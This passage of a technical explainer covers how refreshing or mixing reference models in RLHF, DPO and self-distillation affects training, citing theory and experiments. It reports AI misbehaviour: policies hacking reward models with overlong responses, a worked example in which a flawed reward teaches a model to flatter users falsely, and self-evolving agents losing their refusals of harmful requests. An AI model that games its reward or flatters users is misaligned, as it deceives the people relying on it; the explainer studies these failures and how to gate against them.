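For Pythia 1B, the team also tried lower β values with a fixed reference, but none matched the resets. In one test, they compared β = 0.06 with a fixed reference to β = 0.3 with resets. By the formula, five fully solved rounds at 0.3 should lead to the same policy as one at 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the two policies earned similar scores from the reward model used in training. But the gold model scored the policy trained with resets significantly higher, so the two methods had found different policies.

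The team also kept the original reference and lowered β to β/i in round i, which gives each round the same optimum it would have with resets. This worked better than a constant β but worse than resets.

Their explanation is that long rounds steer the policy toward flat regions, as gradient regularization does. At the start of each round, the reward rises quickly and the gradient is large. After the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's current outputs. The next round therefore starts where the reward model is more reliable, and the penalty keeps the policy near that region, which lowering β with the old reference does not do.

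If this is right, developers should keep training for a while after the reward stops rising before they reset. Longer rounds generally gave better results, but the team judged that 400 steps per round took too much compute. The measurements show only that smaller gradients and a more accurate reward model occur together. An experiment that changed one and observed the other would give stronger evidence.

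Resets did not show the same advantage on general instructions. On AlpacaFarm, they did half a point better than a fixed reference with the 0.5B model, half a point worse with the 1.5B model and 3.6 points worse with the 3B model. In two repeats of the whole procedure with the 1.5B model, resets scored lower in one (22.3% against 25.1%) and higher in the other (42.4% against 38.5%), which had the most accurate reward model. The 0.5B and 3B runs lasted at most 500 steps, long enough for only two resets at the usual interval, which may be too few to help.

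### How the best answer can disappear

The flatness explanation depends on errors in the reward, so it gives little reason to reset the reference when the reward is reliable. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason that applies even to a perfect reward. The equivalence with β/i concerns only the policy that training would eventually reach, and the paper studies what happens before then.

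Their central quantity is response coverage. For one prompt, it is

1 / π(best responses | x)

which is the average number of samples needed to see a response with the highest possible reward. Coverage for a whole dataset is the average of this number over the prompts. A lower number is better. If the policy gives the best answer one time in six, its coverage is 6, while the tool call with a probability of 10⁻⁶ has a coverage of a million.

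In RL, coverage can get much worse even while the average reward rises. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has one prompt and 102 possible responses. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/16. The second-best has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 1/3. The other 100 are worthless and share the remaining probability. For example, the best response could be the new mayor's name, the second-best the old mayor's name, and the others nonsense.

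At each step, the training algorithm changes the score behind each response's probability by an amount proportional to

π(y|x) · (reward of y − average reward)

The average reward at the start is 0.33. The new name's score changes by 0.0625 × 0.67 = 0.04, and the old name's by 0.33 × 0.47 = 0.16. The old name's score rises almost four times as fast, even though its reward is lower, because the policy samples it more often.

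As the nonsense disappears, most of its probability goes to the old name. The average reward climbs toward 0.8, but the new name becomes rarer relative to the old one and eventually rarer than it was at the start. By then, the policy samples the new name so rarely that training hardly reinforces it, and progress stalls for thousands of steps. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse.

A KL penalty toward the original model does not reliably keep the best answer from becoming rare. If the penalty's coefficient β is large, the final policy stays too close to the original model to do well. If β is small enough to allow a nearly optimal policy, the penalty becomes strong only after the best answer is already extremely rare.

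Resetting the reference allows a large β without this limit on the final policy. Within each round, the strong penalty keeps the policy close to its reference, so the best response cannot become much rarer. The next round starts from a slightly better policy. If training solved every round exactly, the probability of the best response would never fall.

Huang and colleagues ran both methods on the small problem with exact gradients and the same learning rate. The target was an average reward of 0.99.

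| Method | β | Steps to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 0.042 | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 1.28 | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps | 1.28 | 520 |

The run with a fixed reference used roughly the largest β that still lets the policy reach the target. With resets, β was 30 times larger. The β/i formula predicts that reaching the target at β = 1.28 takes about 30 fully solved rounds. At 100 steps per round, that is 3,000 steps, close to the 2,911 observed. Resetting every 10 steps was much faster, so a round can be useful without being fully solved.

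### What the theory assumes

The formal result on collapse uses a similar problem in which the best response has a reward of 1 and the second-best has a reward of 1 − 3ε. With a fixed reference, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the best reward and stay there grows exponentially with 1/√ε. For ε = 0.0001, the probability of the best response first falls from one in six to less than one in ten billion.

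In that example, the second-best response has a reward of 0.9997, so the collapse barely lowers the reward. It would matter more if a small difference in reward corresponded to a large difference in quality. This would happen if a learned reward model scored the new mayor's name only slightly above the old one. The correct answer could then disappear without a noticeable change in the average reward.

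The positive result concerns resets. If training solves each of T rounds accurately enough, the final policy's reward falls short of the maximum by at most

β · ln(2C) / T

where C is the original model's coverage. For most prompts, the policy also gives a best response at least half as often as the original model did, throughout training. The required accuracy becomes stricter as the number of rounds grows because errors carry over from one round to the next.

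To turn this into a guarantee about training time, Huang and colleagues assume a simplified model with fixed internal features. Training changes only how the model weights these features, and the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. The theory also treats a response as a single choice, whereas a language model writes it token by token. The collapse result needs fewer assumptions, but it shows only that collapse can happen, not how often in real training.

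The theory is less useful for behaviour that the original model almost never produces. The bound on training time grows in proportion to the original coverage, so learning a tool call with a coverage of a million could still take an impractical number of steps. SFT on examples of the call would teach it more directly.

The theory also defines the best response as the one with the highest reward. If a flawed judge gives its top score to a page of stray brackets, the same guarantee preserves the policy's chance of writing that page.

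### Resets in large training runs

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and the first RL stage of R1 with a KL penalty (β = 0.001), replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps (*DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI, 2025). R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so its reference was replaced 25 times before the end. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that frequent replacement is compatible with large gains, but not that it caused them.

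In R1's second RL stage, DeepSeek also limited learned, preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. It evidently did not rely on the KL penalty alone to prevent reward hacking.

During the long training described in *Scaling Up RL*, part of NVIDIA's ProRL project, the team reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving, not on a fixed schedule. They cleared the optimizer's state at the same time. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model took eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours.

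An early comparison in this sequence best isolates the effect of the resets. Scores on a programming benchmark dropped sharply when the team extended the first run. After they did a hard reset and continued with the same data and settings, validation scores kept improving. But the reset changed both the reference and the optimizer's state, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

Later runs changed more than the reference. The team added instruction-following data, penalized responses that did not end properly, doubled the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 32 and finally doubled the maximum length. By the end, average scores had risen by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the requested tags, which the starting model had consistently failed to do. An old reference penalizes new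 formats like this, but the low β of 0.0001 would have made the penalty small.

Neither run tests the theory of Huang and colleagues well, since the theory requires a strong penalty in each round. At DeepSeek's β of 0.001, a reward gap of 1 adds 1,000 to the log-odds in a single fully solved round. By the formula, one such round would be enough to make even an extremely rare tool call common.

A more likely benefit is that replacing the reference prevents the very large updates toward obsolete answers that the k3 estimator, which both companies put in the loss, occasionally causes. This lasts until the policy and reference drift apart again. NVIDIA's team saw sudden jumps in measured divergence when progress stalled, which fits this explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

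### The Kimi models

The Kimi models put a moving reference in the loss without a separate KL penalty. Huang and colleagues describe the method that Moonshot AI used for Kimi K1.5 and K2. In each round, the policy from the start of the round, π_t, writes the responses and also serves as the reference. Training then minimizes

(β · ln [π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − (r(x,y) − r̄(x)))²

where r̄(x) is the average reward of π_t's responses to the prompt. The loss tells the policy to make a response more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below, with β setting the size of the change.

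The formula comes from the same rearrangement as DPO, with r̄ in place of the exact term β · ln Z. This approximation is accurate only when β is large relative to the differences in reward. Suppose half of the responses earn 1 and half earn 0, so the average is 0.5. At β = 1, the loss has target probabilities of 82% for the successful responses and 30% for the others, which add up to 113%. At β = 10, the targets are 52.6% and 47.6%, which add up to just over 100%. The policy can never match both targets exactly, but it can come closer when β is larger.

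A larger β also reduces how much each round changes the policy, so this method depends on updating the reference. Huang and colleagues prove that the method avoids coverage collapse under their simplified model, although their bound on the number of steps is somewhat worse than the one for ordinary RL with resets. They note that online versions of DPO, which collect new responses but keep the original reference in the loss, remain vulnerable to collapse. These theoretical results don't show how much the moving reference contributed to the Kimi models' performance.

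### Updating the reference in DPO

In DPO, a reset changes how strongly the policy learns from each pair. In the earlier example of premature satisfaction, the pair's weight had fallen to 0.119 even though the policy still ranked the pair wrongly. Copying the policy into the reference makes their margins equal and brings the weight back to 0.5, so the policy can continue to learn from the pair.

The reset also restores the weight of every other pair, including mislabeled ones. If a labeler marked "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, each reset makes training push the model toward that error again.

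Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach as TR-DPO in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. They were addressing a different problem, DPO's tendency to shift probability toward responses outside the training pairs. They suspect that this shift becomes hard to reverse because the loss flattens as the policy moves away from the reference, and that updating the reference restores the loss's curvature. In a toy problem with 100 random seeds, updating the reference reduced the probability of unseen sequences.

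They also applied the idea to two related methods: IPO, which uses a squared loss, and KTO, which scores preferred and rejected responses separately. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B.

| Starting model and method | Fixed reference | Weighted update every step (α = 0.8) | Full replacement every 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
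| Base, IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| Base, KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| Instruct, DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Instruct, IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Instruct, KTO | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

Updating the reference raised the score in every row, by up to 15 points. The scores for the fixed reference come from the SimPO paper, whose setup the team reproduced, so small differences in training or evaluation could explain part of the gap.

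Results with Pythia were less consistent. GPT-4 compared TR-DPO and ordinary DPO summaries of 500 Reddit posts. With the reference replaced every 512 steps, TR-DPO won 49.4% to 41.0% with the 6.9-billion-parameter model but lost 42.0% to 45.6% with the 12-billion-parameter one. The remaining comparisons were ties.

When Ackermann and colleagues tried TR-DPO on the same task, it changed the win rate by −1.4 to +1.8 points across their four models. They suggest that resets help RL more because an RL policy can exploit sharp errors in a reward model, whereas DPO has no separate reward model.

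Gorbatovski and colleagues also asked whether a lower β would be enough. They trained Pythia 2.8B on conversations at several values of β, and GPT-4 rated the responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness and harmlessness. Models trained with fixed and updated references received similar ratings when they stayed close to the SFT model. Farther away, ratings with the fixed reference began to fall, while ratings with the updated reference reached a higher peak. The updated reference therefore led to better responses at the same distance from the SFT model, which supports Ackermann and colleagues' finding that lowering β is not a full substitute for updating the reference.

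### Fast and slow averages

The weighted update in TR-DPO has the same formula as an EMA, but it moves the reference far faster than an EMA usually does. At α = 0.8, the reference is on average only a quarter of a step behind the policy. The policy and reference margins are then almost equal, so the weight of every pair stays near 0.5 throughout training. In effect, the loss has almost no reference, and it does not reduce the push on pairs that the policy has already learned. The good results at α = 0.8 are therefore weak evidence about how well a slow average would work.

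There is less evidence for slow averages. Zhang and Ba's *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses one as the reference for RL. In the distillation experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, described earlier, an EMA teacher also worked better than either a frozen teacher or the current student. A slow average lags behind the policy, so the two stay different enough for the penalty to have an effect. The right speed probably depends on the task. For hard replacements in TR-DPO, the interval that worked well was 32 steps in one set of experiments and 512 in another.

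## How refreshed references fail

A refresh copies everything the policy has learned into the reference, including unwanted behaviors. The penalty then no longer discourages those behaviors, because it measures distance from a model that already has them.

### How small steps add up

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The original model gives a flattering, false answer with probability 10⁻³ and an honest one otherwise. The reward is mistakenly 0.2 higher for the flattering answer, and β is 0.1, so each fully solved round adds 2 to the log-odds of flattery.

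| Round | Flattering answers | Divergence from the round's reference (nats) | Divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.45 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.16 | 6.4 |

With a fixed reference, the optimal rate of flattery would stay at 0.7% no matter how long training continued. Five refreshed rounds have the same optimum as a single round with β = 0.02.

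These numbers don't depend on whether the rewarded answer is true. The table would be identical if that answer were the new mayor's name, with the same starting probability and reward advantage. Refreshing the reference therefore removes an obstacle to both good and bad learning, and only the reward determines which happens.

The table also shows that limiting the divergence in each round does not limit the total distance from the original model. A limit of 0.5 nats per round would never have stopped training, because the largest divergence in any round is 0.45 nats. The five divergences add up to less than 1 nat, yet the final policy is 6.4 nats from the original.

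The KL divergences from successive rounds do not add up to the KL divergence from the original model, because each one is an average over the newer policy's responses. In the first round, the log-ratio of the flattering answer is about 2, but fewer than 1% of responses are flattering, so it adds little to the average. By the fifth round, the log-ratio against the original is almost 7 and 96% of responses are flattering, so it makes up most of the average.

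This is also why the resets that Huang and colleagues recommend can let a policy reach the highest possible reward despite a strong penalty in each round. If the reward favours flattery, the policy learns to flatter users.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied what happens when each round of training starts from the previous round's result. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on general instructions for four rounds. Before each round, a "gold" reward model compared new responses from the current policy, and they trained a new reward model on those comparisons.

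The team tried three starting points for each round: the latest policy, a blend of that policy's weights with the weights it had started from, and the SFT model. When each round started from the latest policy, the policy over-optimized the reward model in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward models were retrained on new comparisons. Blending worked better on average, but the runs that had over-optimized most did not recover. Returning to the SFT model every round was the most robust choice, but it discarded the previous round's progress.

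The experiment changed the starting policy as well as the reference, and β was only 0.0001, so most of the damage probably carried over through the policy's weights rather than the reference. But resetting the reference can also preserve damage, because it leaves a damaged policy in place and removes the pull back toward the undamaged one.

### Refreshing at the wrong moment

A bad refresh can do more harm in distillation than in RL, because the copied model becomes the target and not just a restraint.

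Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, tested this with Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice chemistry questions. The student answers each question four times. The teacher, an earlier copy of the student, then scores the tokens of each answer after seeing a correct answer from the other three. The team varied only how the teacher's weights followed the student's. Scores are the average accuracy over 16 answers to each of 210 test questions.

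When the teacher copied the student at every step, responses grew past 8,000 tokens by step 10, and the team stopped the run at step 16. Copying every second step delayed the failure. The average response jumped from about 2,600 tokens at step 87 to 6,700 at step 88, and the final score was 0.225. The nearly identical teacher reinforced the student's drift instead of correcting it, as also happened when Shenfeld and colleagues used the current student as its own teacher.

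Copying new weights into the teacher every 50 steps gave the best score after 100 steps, 0.755, compared with 0.697 for a teacher that never changed. Intervals from 3 to 20 steps scored between 0.596 and 0.673 with no clear pattern, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise. The 100-step test also provides little evidence about repeated refreshing, since only the refresh at step 50 could affect the result.

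The team then trained for 300 steps:

| Teacher | Final score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Copied every 50 steps | 0.000 | 0.744 |
| Copied every 50 steps, then frozen from step 100 | 0.765 | 0.768 |
| Never changed | 0.725 | 0.738 |
| EMA, α = 0.04 | 0.713 | 0.798 |
| Gated refresh | 0.806 | 0.809 |

When the reference was replaced with a copy of the student every 50 steps, accuracy peaked at step 187, fell to zero at step 189 and never recovered. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the refresh at step 150, when the student's next-token probabilities were unusually spread out. They argue that this refresh made a temporary disturbance permanent, and that later refreshes copied a model that was already producing repetitive text.

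The frozen version in the second row supports part of this account. It skipped every refresh after step 100 and did not collapse, so the later refreshes probably caused the collapse. This does not show that the student's state at step 150 was the reason, and accuracy kept reaching new highs for 37 steps after the refresh at that step. The collapse occurred in all three chemistry runs, between steps 189 and 230, and in all three biology runs. Physics and tool use had no such collapse, although the tool-use score fell from a peak of 0.612 to 0.467.

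The EMA teacher failed more slowly. The student's entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0 over the run, and its accuracy ended well below its peak. At α = 0.04, the EMA's weights are about 24 steps old on average, almost the same as for a teacher copied every 50 steps, so age does not explain the difference between them. The EMA absorbs part of every fluctuation in the student, while a periodically copied teacher stays fixed between copies.

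This may help explain why Shenfeld and colleagues found that an EMA teacher worked better than a frozen one. In the chemistry experiment, the EMA teacher was also slightly ahead of the frozen teacher after 100 steps (0.713 against 0.697), but it was slightly behind after 300 (0.713 against 0.725).

### Waiting for proven improvement

The gated version copies the student only if three conditions hold:

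1. At least 30 steps have passed since the last refresh.
2. The average reward over the last 5 steps is more than 0.05 above its level at the last refresh.
3. Over the same steps, the longest response is less than 3.2 times the average length.

Under the second condition, each refresh raises the reward needed for the next one. On chemistry, the teacher changed at steps 45, 85 and 130. The reward then had to exceed 0.894, which it never did, so the teacher stayed frozen for the remaining 170 steps while test accuracy rose from 0.752 to 0.806.

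Removing the reward condition doubled the number of refreshes to six, and the run collapsed at step 218. Removing the minimum wait led to 12 refreshes and a final score of 0.731. Without the length condition, the final score was 0.771. All three weakened versions peaked at 0.768 or higher, so a developer who looked only at peak accuracy would have missed most of the difference.

The team set the thresholds using the 100-step chemistry runs, then applied them unchanged to other tasks. The gated teacher had the best final score on each, but its lead was small on biology, where it scored 0.485 and the EMA scored 0.471 on a test set of 50 questions. Its lead was larger on tool use, where it scored 0.536 and the EMA scored 0.481.

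### Fresh but stable teachers

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, also used a copy of the student as the teacher and put a correct solution in the teacher's prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics for 50 steps. In one comparison, an EMA teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student at every step, while another teacher moved 40% of the way once every ten steps and stayed frozen in between. These schedules move the teacher by about the same total amount, because ten moves of 5% cover about 40% of the gap.

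| Teacher | AIME | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.7 | 67.4 |
| Frozen | 56.4 | 71.9 |
| EMA, 5% every step | 34.4 | 65.3 |
| Moved 40% every ten steps | 55.0 | 71.8 |
| Fully replaced every ten steps | 57.5 | 72.9 |

The fast EMA lost almost all the gain on AIME, and the matched teacher kept it. Wang and colleagues explain that the teacher corrects every token, so a small fluctuation in its weights affects the student thousands of times within one response. The student then passes the fluctuation back to the teacher. Freezing the teacher for ten steps gives the student a fixed target and interrupts this loop.

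The evidence that a frozen teacher becomes outdated is weaker. The divergence between teacher and student gradually shrank, which the team interprets as a sign that the teacher had less to teach. Replacing the teacher every ten steps raised the average by only one point, and slower EMAs did about as well as the frozen teacher. A run of 50 steps may be too short for an outdated teacher to matter much.

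For training on tool use, the frozen teacher had the best average over six benchmarks (68.2, against 67.2 for the 5% EMA and less for slower ones). It also did better on held-out tool calls from the same dataset as the training examples (55.5 against 52.8). The 5% EMA scored slightly higher on BFCLv4, a separate benchmark of tool calling (77.7 against 76.0). Tool calls are short and follow a strict format, so perhaps the original model was a good enough teacher once given a correct call. In that case, a refresh would add little new information but still copy the student's errors into the teacher.

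The worst failure came when the team trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With the 5% EMA, average accuracy fell from 55.3% after the second task to almost zero after the third. The model endlessly repeated the LaTeX command that draws a box around a final answer. The mathematics and science prompts included an instruction to box the answer, but the tool-use prompts did not. Each time the student wrote the command, the teacher, an average of recent versions of the student, gave it a high probability, and the next update made it more common.

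The divergence between student and teacher dropped sharply during this collapse because both models had developed the same fault. Anyone monitoring only the distance from the current reference would have seen it improve. Putting coding rather than tool use third avoided the total collapse, but tool-use scores still fell to almost zero.

A frozen teacher prevented the collapse but not the forgetting. With it, the model's average after all four tasks was 52.6%, down from 61.6% before training. GRPO without any KL penalty ended at 69.9%, but those runs used a learning rate ten times lower, so the comparison does not prove that training with no reference is safer.

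### Do refusals and honesty erode?

These experiments measured accuracy but not safety. No published study seems to have tracked refusals or honesty across repeated reference refreshes, with a fixed reference for comparison, so we don't know how often the failure in the flattery example happens in practice.

The closest evidence comes from models that train on tasks they generate themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran one such method, Absolute-Zero, on two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models for 200 steps. Every ten steps they tested the models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The share of safe responses trended downward over the run, with no sudden drop. They also tested SEAgent, a computer-using agent trained on tasks built around its recent failures. After training, it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing links.

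The study did not vary the reference, so it cannot show that refreshing causes or speeds up this decline. One of the two models tracked over time was also a base model, which had little safety training to lose. But a comparison with only the latest reference would tend to miss such a gradual decline.

Safety can also decline while performance improves, even if no weights change. *SEABench* (2026) tested agents that update their stored instructions and memories. The updates raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%, but safety failures rose from 833 to 1,105 in 3,435 attempts. In a similar experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after the agent accumulated strategies from earlier tasks. A gate based only on task success would have allowed both changes.

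### What a refresh gate should check

Guo and colleagues' gate checks time, reward and response length, so a false compliment of ordinary length could pass. In the flattery example, the first round raises the average reward by only about 0.001, and the gate requires 0.05. If nothing else improved, the gate would stay closed and flattery would remain at 0.7%. But a refresh copies the whole policy, so if the model also improved enough at chemistry to open the gate, the flattery would enter the reference too.

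*Scaling Up RL* uses almost the opposite trigger, refreshing the reference when validation scores fall or stall. This makes sense if the penalty is blocking progress, but scores can also fall because the policy has degraded. A developer who can't tell which is happening could use a snapshot from before the fall as the new reference.

The size of the policy gradient is another warning sign that takes little compute to track. In a run with a language-model judge, Ackermann and colleagues saw it rise while reward hacking made the true reward collapse. Tracking it would probably not reveal that a judge consistently prefers flattery, because the gradient can shrink again once the policy has learned to flatter.

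A gate therefore also needs tests that do not use the training reward. For refusals, these could be a fixed set of harmful requests and similar harmless ones, so that a model cannot pass by refusing everything. For honesty, they could be questions with known answers in which the user states a wrong belief or asks for praise of poor work. The developer should keep these prompts out of training and hold some back from the gate, since repeatedly choosing checkpoints by the same test makes its results less reliable.

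One overall refusal count is not enough, because it can hide refusals falling on some topics and rising on others. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counted refusals before and after fine-tuning models to sound warmer. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, refusals fell from 633 to 50 on medical questions but rose from 18 to 80 on trivia. These counts include refusals for any reason, so a fall is not always a loss of safety.

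Each new reference should be compared with the original model as well as the reference it replaces. Suppose the original refuses 98% of 500 harmful requests, and each refresh lowers that rate by half a point. A single comparison has a sampling error of about 0.9 points, so every refresh would look harmless. After ten refreshes the rate would be 93%, and a comparison with the original would clearly show the loss. A rule that allowed each refresh to lose up to 2 points from the previous reference could permit a loss of 20 points over ten refreshes.

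Some differences between models are only noise. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) compared models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, checking item by item where one declined to answer and the other did not. For ordinary fine-tuning, the measured loss of abstentions ranged from 1.7% to 22.9%. A developer should therefore compare the reference with itself across repeated samples, and if possible with a second training run, before deciding how large a loss should block a refresh.

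The developer can make these comparisons by keeping a permanent copy of the original. The developer needs to load it only for the tests, and it doesn't hold back training because it adds no penalty to the reward. It should not serve as the answer key, because grading against it would mark "Brandt" as wrong. The developer needs independently checked answers to decide which changes are improvements, and the original's results to see how far behaviour has moved.

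Blocking a refresh helps only if the existing penalty is strong enough to keep flattery rare. At β = 0.1, the old reference holds flattery at 0.7%. At DeepSeek's β of 0.001, the same reward error adds 200 to the log-odds in one fully solved round, so flattery could dominate the policy's responses before the first refresh. The developer would then have to correct the reward and return to an earlier policy, because keeping the old reference would not undo what the policy had learned.

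## Mixed references and selective penalties

Refreshing the reference discards the old model, including behaviour that was still right. A developer can instead combine the old model with a newer one, or penalize distance from the old model only on some prompts. Either way, the developer must decide, by judgment or by a rule, where the old model is still right.

### Geometric and arithmetic means

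Let π_0 be the old model and π_1 a newer one, with weights 1 − w and w. The simplest combination penalizes the policy's distance from each:

β · [(1 − w) · KL(π‖π_0) + w · KL(π‖π_1)]

Both terms average over the policy's own responses, so we can add their log-ratios:

(1 − w) · ln(π/π_0) + w · ln(π/π_1) = ln π − ln(π_0^(1−w) · π_1^w)

Apart from a constant for each prompt, the two penalties therefore equal a single penalty for distance from the models' weighted geometric mean. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, prove this for any number of references. With two, the exact optimum is

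π\*(y|x) = π_0(y|x)^(1−w) · π_1(y|x)^w · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

When there are only two possible answers, the geometric mean of two models averages their log-odds. If the old model gives the new mayor's name a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the newer model gives it 0.9, the log-odds are −9.2 and 2.2. With equal weights they average −3.5, which gives the new mayor's name a probability of 3%. The correct name becomes as likely as the obsolete one only when the newer model's weight reaches 0.81.

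An arithmetic mean adds the probabilities themselves:

m(y|x) = (1 − w) · π_0(y|x) + w · π_1(y|x)

With equal weights, the new name gets 45%. The first term cannot be negative, so m is at least w · π_1, and therefore

ln(π/m) ≤ ln(π/π_1) + ln(1/w)

Averaging over the policy's responses gives

KL(π‖m) ≤ KL(π‖π_1) + ln(1/w)

Keeping the old model in the mixture adds at most ln(1/w) nats to the distance from the newer model. With equal weights, that is 0.69 nats, or 0.07 of reward at β = 0.1. By the same argument, including the newer model adds at most ln(1/(1 − w)) nats to the distance from the old model.

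In the table, each behaviour is a choice between two responses, and the weights are equal. The last row is the flattery example, with a newer model that has learned to flatter.

| Behaviour | Old model | Newer model | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 10⁻⁶ | 95% | 0.4% | 48% |
| New fact | 10⁻⁴ | 90% | 3% | 45% |
| Refusal | 10⁻³ | 95% | 12% | 48% |
| Flattery | 10⁻³ | 75% | 5% | 38% |

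Under the geometric mean, a very low probability from either model nearly rules out a response. This discourages flattery, but also the three behaviours the developer wants. Under the arithmetic mean, a high probability from either model is enough to keep the penalty low, whether the response is good or bad. Neither formula uses any information about which model is right.

### Mixing responses or tokens

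The limit of ln(1/w) nats applies when m mixes whole responses, as if a coin toss chose one model to write the entire text. The program scores a finished response by averaging the total probabilities that the two models assign to it.

Averaging the models' next-token probabilities at every position is like tossing the coin again for each token. The extra distance can then reach ln(1/w) nats per token. Suppose each token in a 20-token tool call has a probability of 50% under the old model and almost 100% under the newer one. The whole-response mixture gives the call a probability of about 50%, a distance of 0.69 nats. The token mixture gives each token 75%, so the call's probability is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, a distance of 5.8 nats. If only the first token were improbable under the old model, the two mixtures would give the call the same probability.

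A program can still compute the whole-response mixture one token at a time. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the tokens so far, then rescales the weights to sum to one. After five tokens of the call, the newer model's weight rises from 50% to 97%. The drawback is that the old model then has little influence on the rest of the response, even if the policy follows the call with flattery.

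The geometric mean doesn't have this problem when it comes from two KL penalties, because log-ratios add up over tokens.

### Exact solutions and sample bounds

The arithmetic mean also appears if the developer penalizes forward KL to each reference. Aminian and colleagues show that the optimum is then

π\*(y|x) = β · m(y|x) / (c(x) − r(x,y))

where c(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. They point out that the geometric mean covers only responses that every reference can produce, while the arithmetic mean covers those that any of them can produce.

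They also bound the harm from learning the reward from a limited number of comparisons, n. They assume that labelers compare responses sampled from the mixture, that rewards lie between 0 and R, and that the true reward function is one of N candidates. Under reverse KL, with probability at least 1 − δ, the penalized objective falls short of its best value by at most

128 · e^(4R) · R² · C · ln(N/δ) / (β · n)

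The coverage constant C is the largest ratio of a policy's probability for a response to the mixture's probability for it, among policies within a set distance of the mixture. The shortfall in the true reward alone shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. Under forward KL, both shortfalls shrink at this slower rate.

These bounds are too loose for a developer to use in deciding how much data to collect. With R = 1, β = 0.1, δ = 0.05, a million candidate reward functions and the best possible coverage (C = 1), the first bound falls to 1, the upper limit on the reward, only after about 1.2 million comparisons.

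The dependence on C is more informative. If we allow every policy, C for the mayor question is one divided by the lowest probability the mixture gives any answer. C is 10,000 for the old model alone, 34 for the geometric mean and 2.2 for the arithmetic mean. A reference that names the new mayor once in 10,000 responses gives labelers almost no chance to mark that answer as better.

### Keeping some weight on the original

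Most experiments with two references do not pair an old model with a fixed newer one. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) penalized distance from both the original SFT model and the current policy, so their second reference changed during training.

On a test of helpful dialogue judged by Qwen2-72B-Instruct, ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty beat the SFT model in 81% of comparisons. Adding the second penalty raised this to 88%, or 90% when the team also kept the usual limit on the size of each update.

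The team then built a simpler method based on the same two penalties and varied the original model's weight, a. Lower values improved the results but made responses longer. At a = 0, the policy hacked the reward. It wrote needlessly long responses, and 8% of them never ended properly. The team used a = 0.1 as its main setting, so a small weight on an old model can still be useful.

The formula for the optimum shows why. Suppose the reward stays the same and training continues until the policy stops changing. The current policy then appears on both sides of the formula, and solving for it gives

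π(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/(a · β))

This is the optimum for a fixed original reference with a coefficient of a · β. Plain resets weaken the penalty without limit, whereas a weight of 0.1 on the original reference limits the weakening to the equivalent of ten fully solved rounds.

Ten rounds may still be too many, because in the flattery example five rounds at β = 0.1 raised flattery from 0.1% to 96%. With a = 0.5 the limit is two rounds, and flattery would settle at 5%. The same limit applies to good behaviour, so a developer who raises a to restrain flattery also limits how far the policy can shift toward the new mayor's name.

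### Several references in DPO

*Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2024) adapts DPO to several references. It maximizes a lower bound on the objective, which replaces the geometric mean with a harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is even stricter and gives the new mayor's name a probability of only 0.1%.

Two other rules determine how much each reference counts. One gives more weight to the model with the larger gap between its log-probabilities for the two responses, on the assumption that a larger gap means more confidence. In the mayor example, the old model would get 81% of the weight because its gap is larger, even though it prefers the wrong response. The other rule takes the model that training starts from as the first reference and keeps every other reference's log-probability within a set percentage of that model's. This leaves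 the other model with little influence, whether it is the old one or the newer one.

The method ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO by 0.3 to 6.5 percentage points on three small preference datasets, with Llama and Mistral models as each other's second reference. The ranking score includes the combined reference, so part of the gain may come from the reference and not from what the policy learned. In a later comparison with seven candidate references, ordinary DPO beat every multi-reference method tested when its single reference was any of six of the seven.

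### Averaging weights

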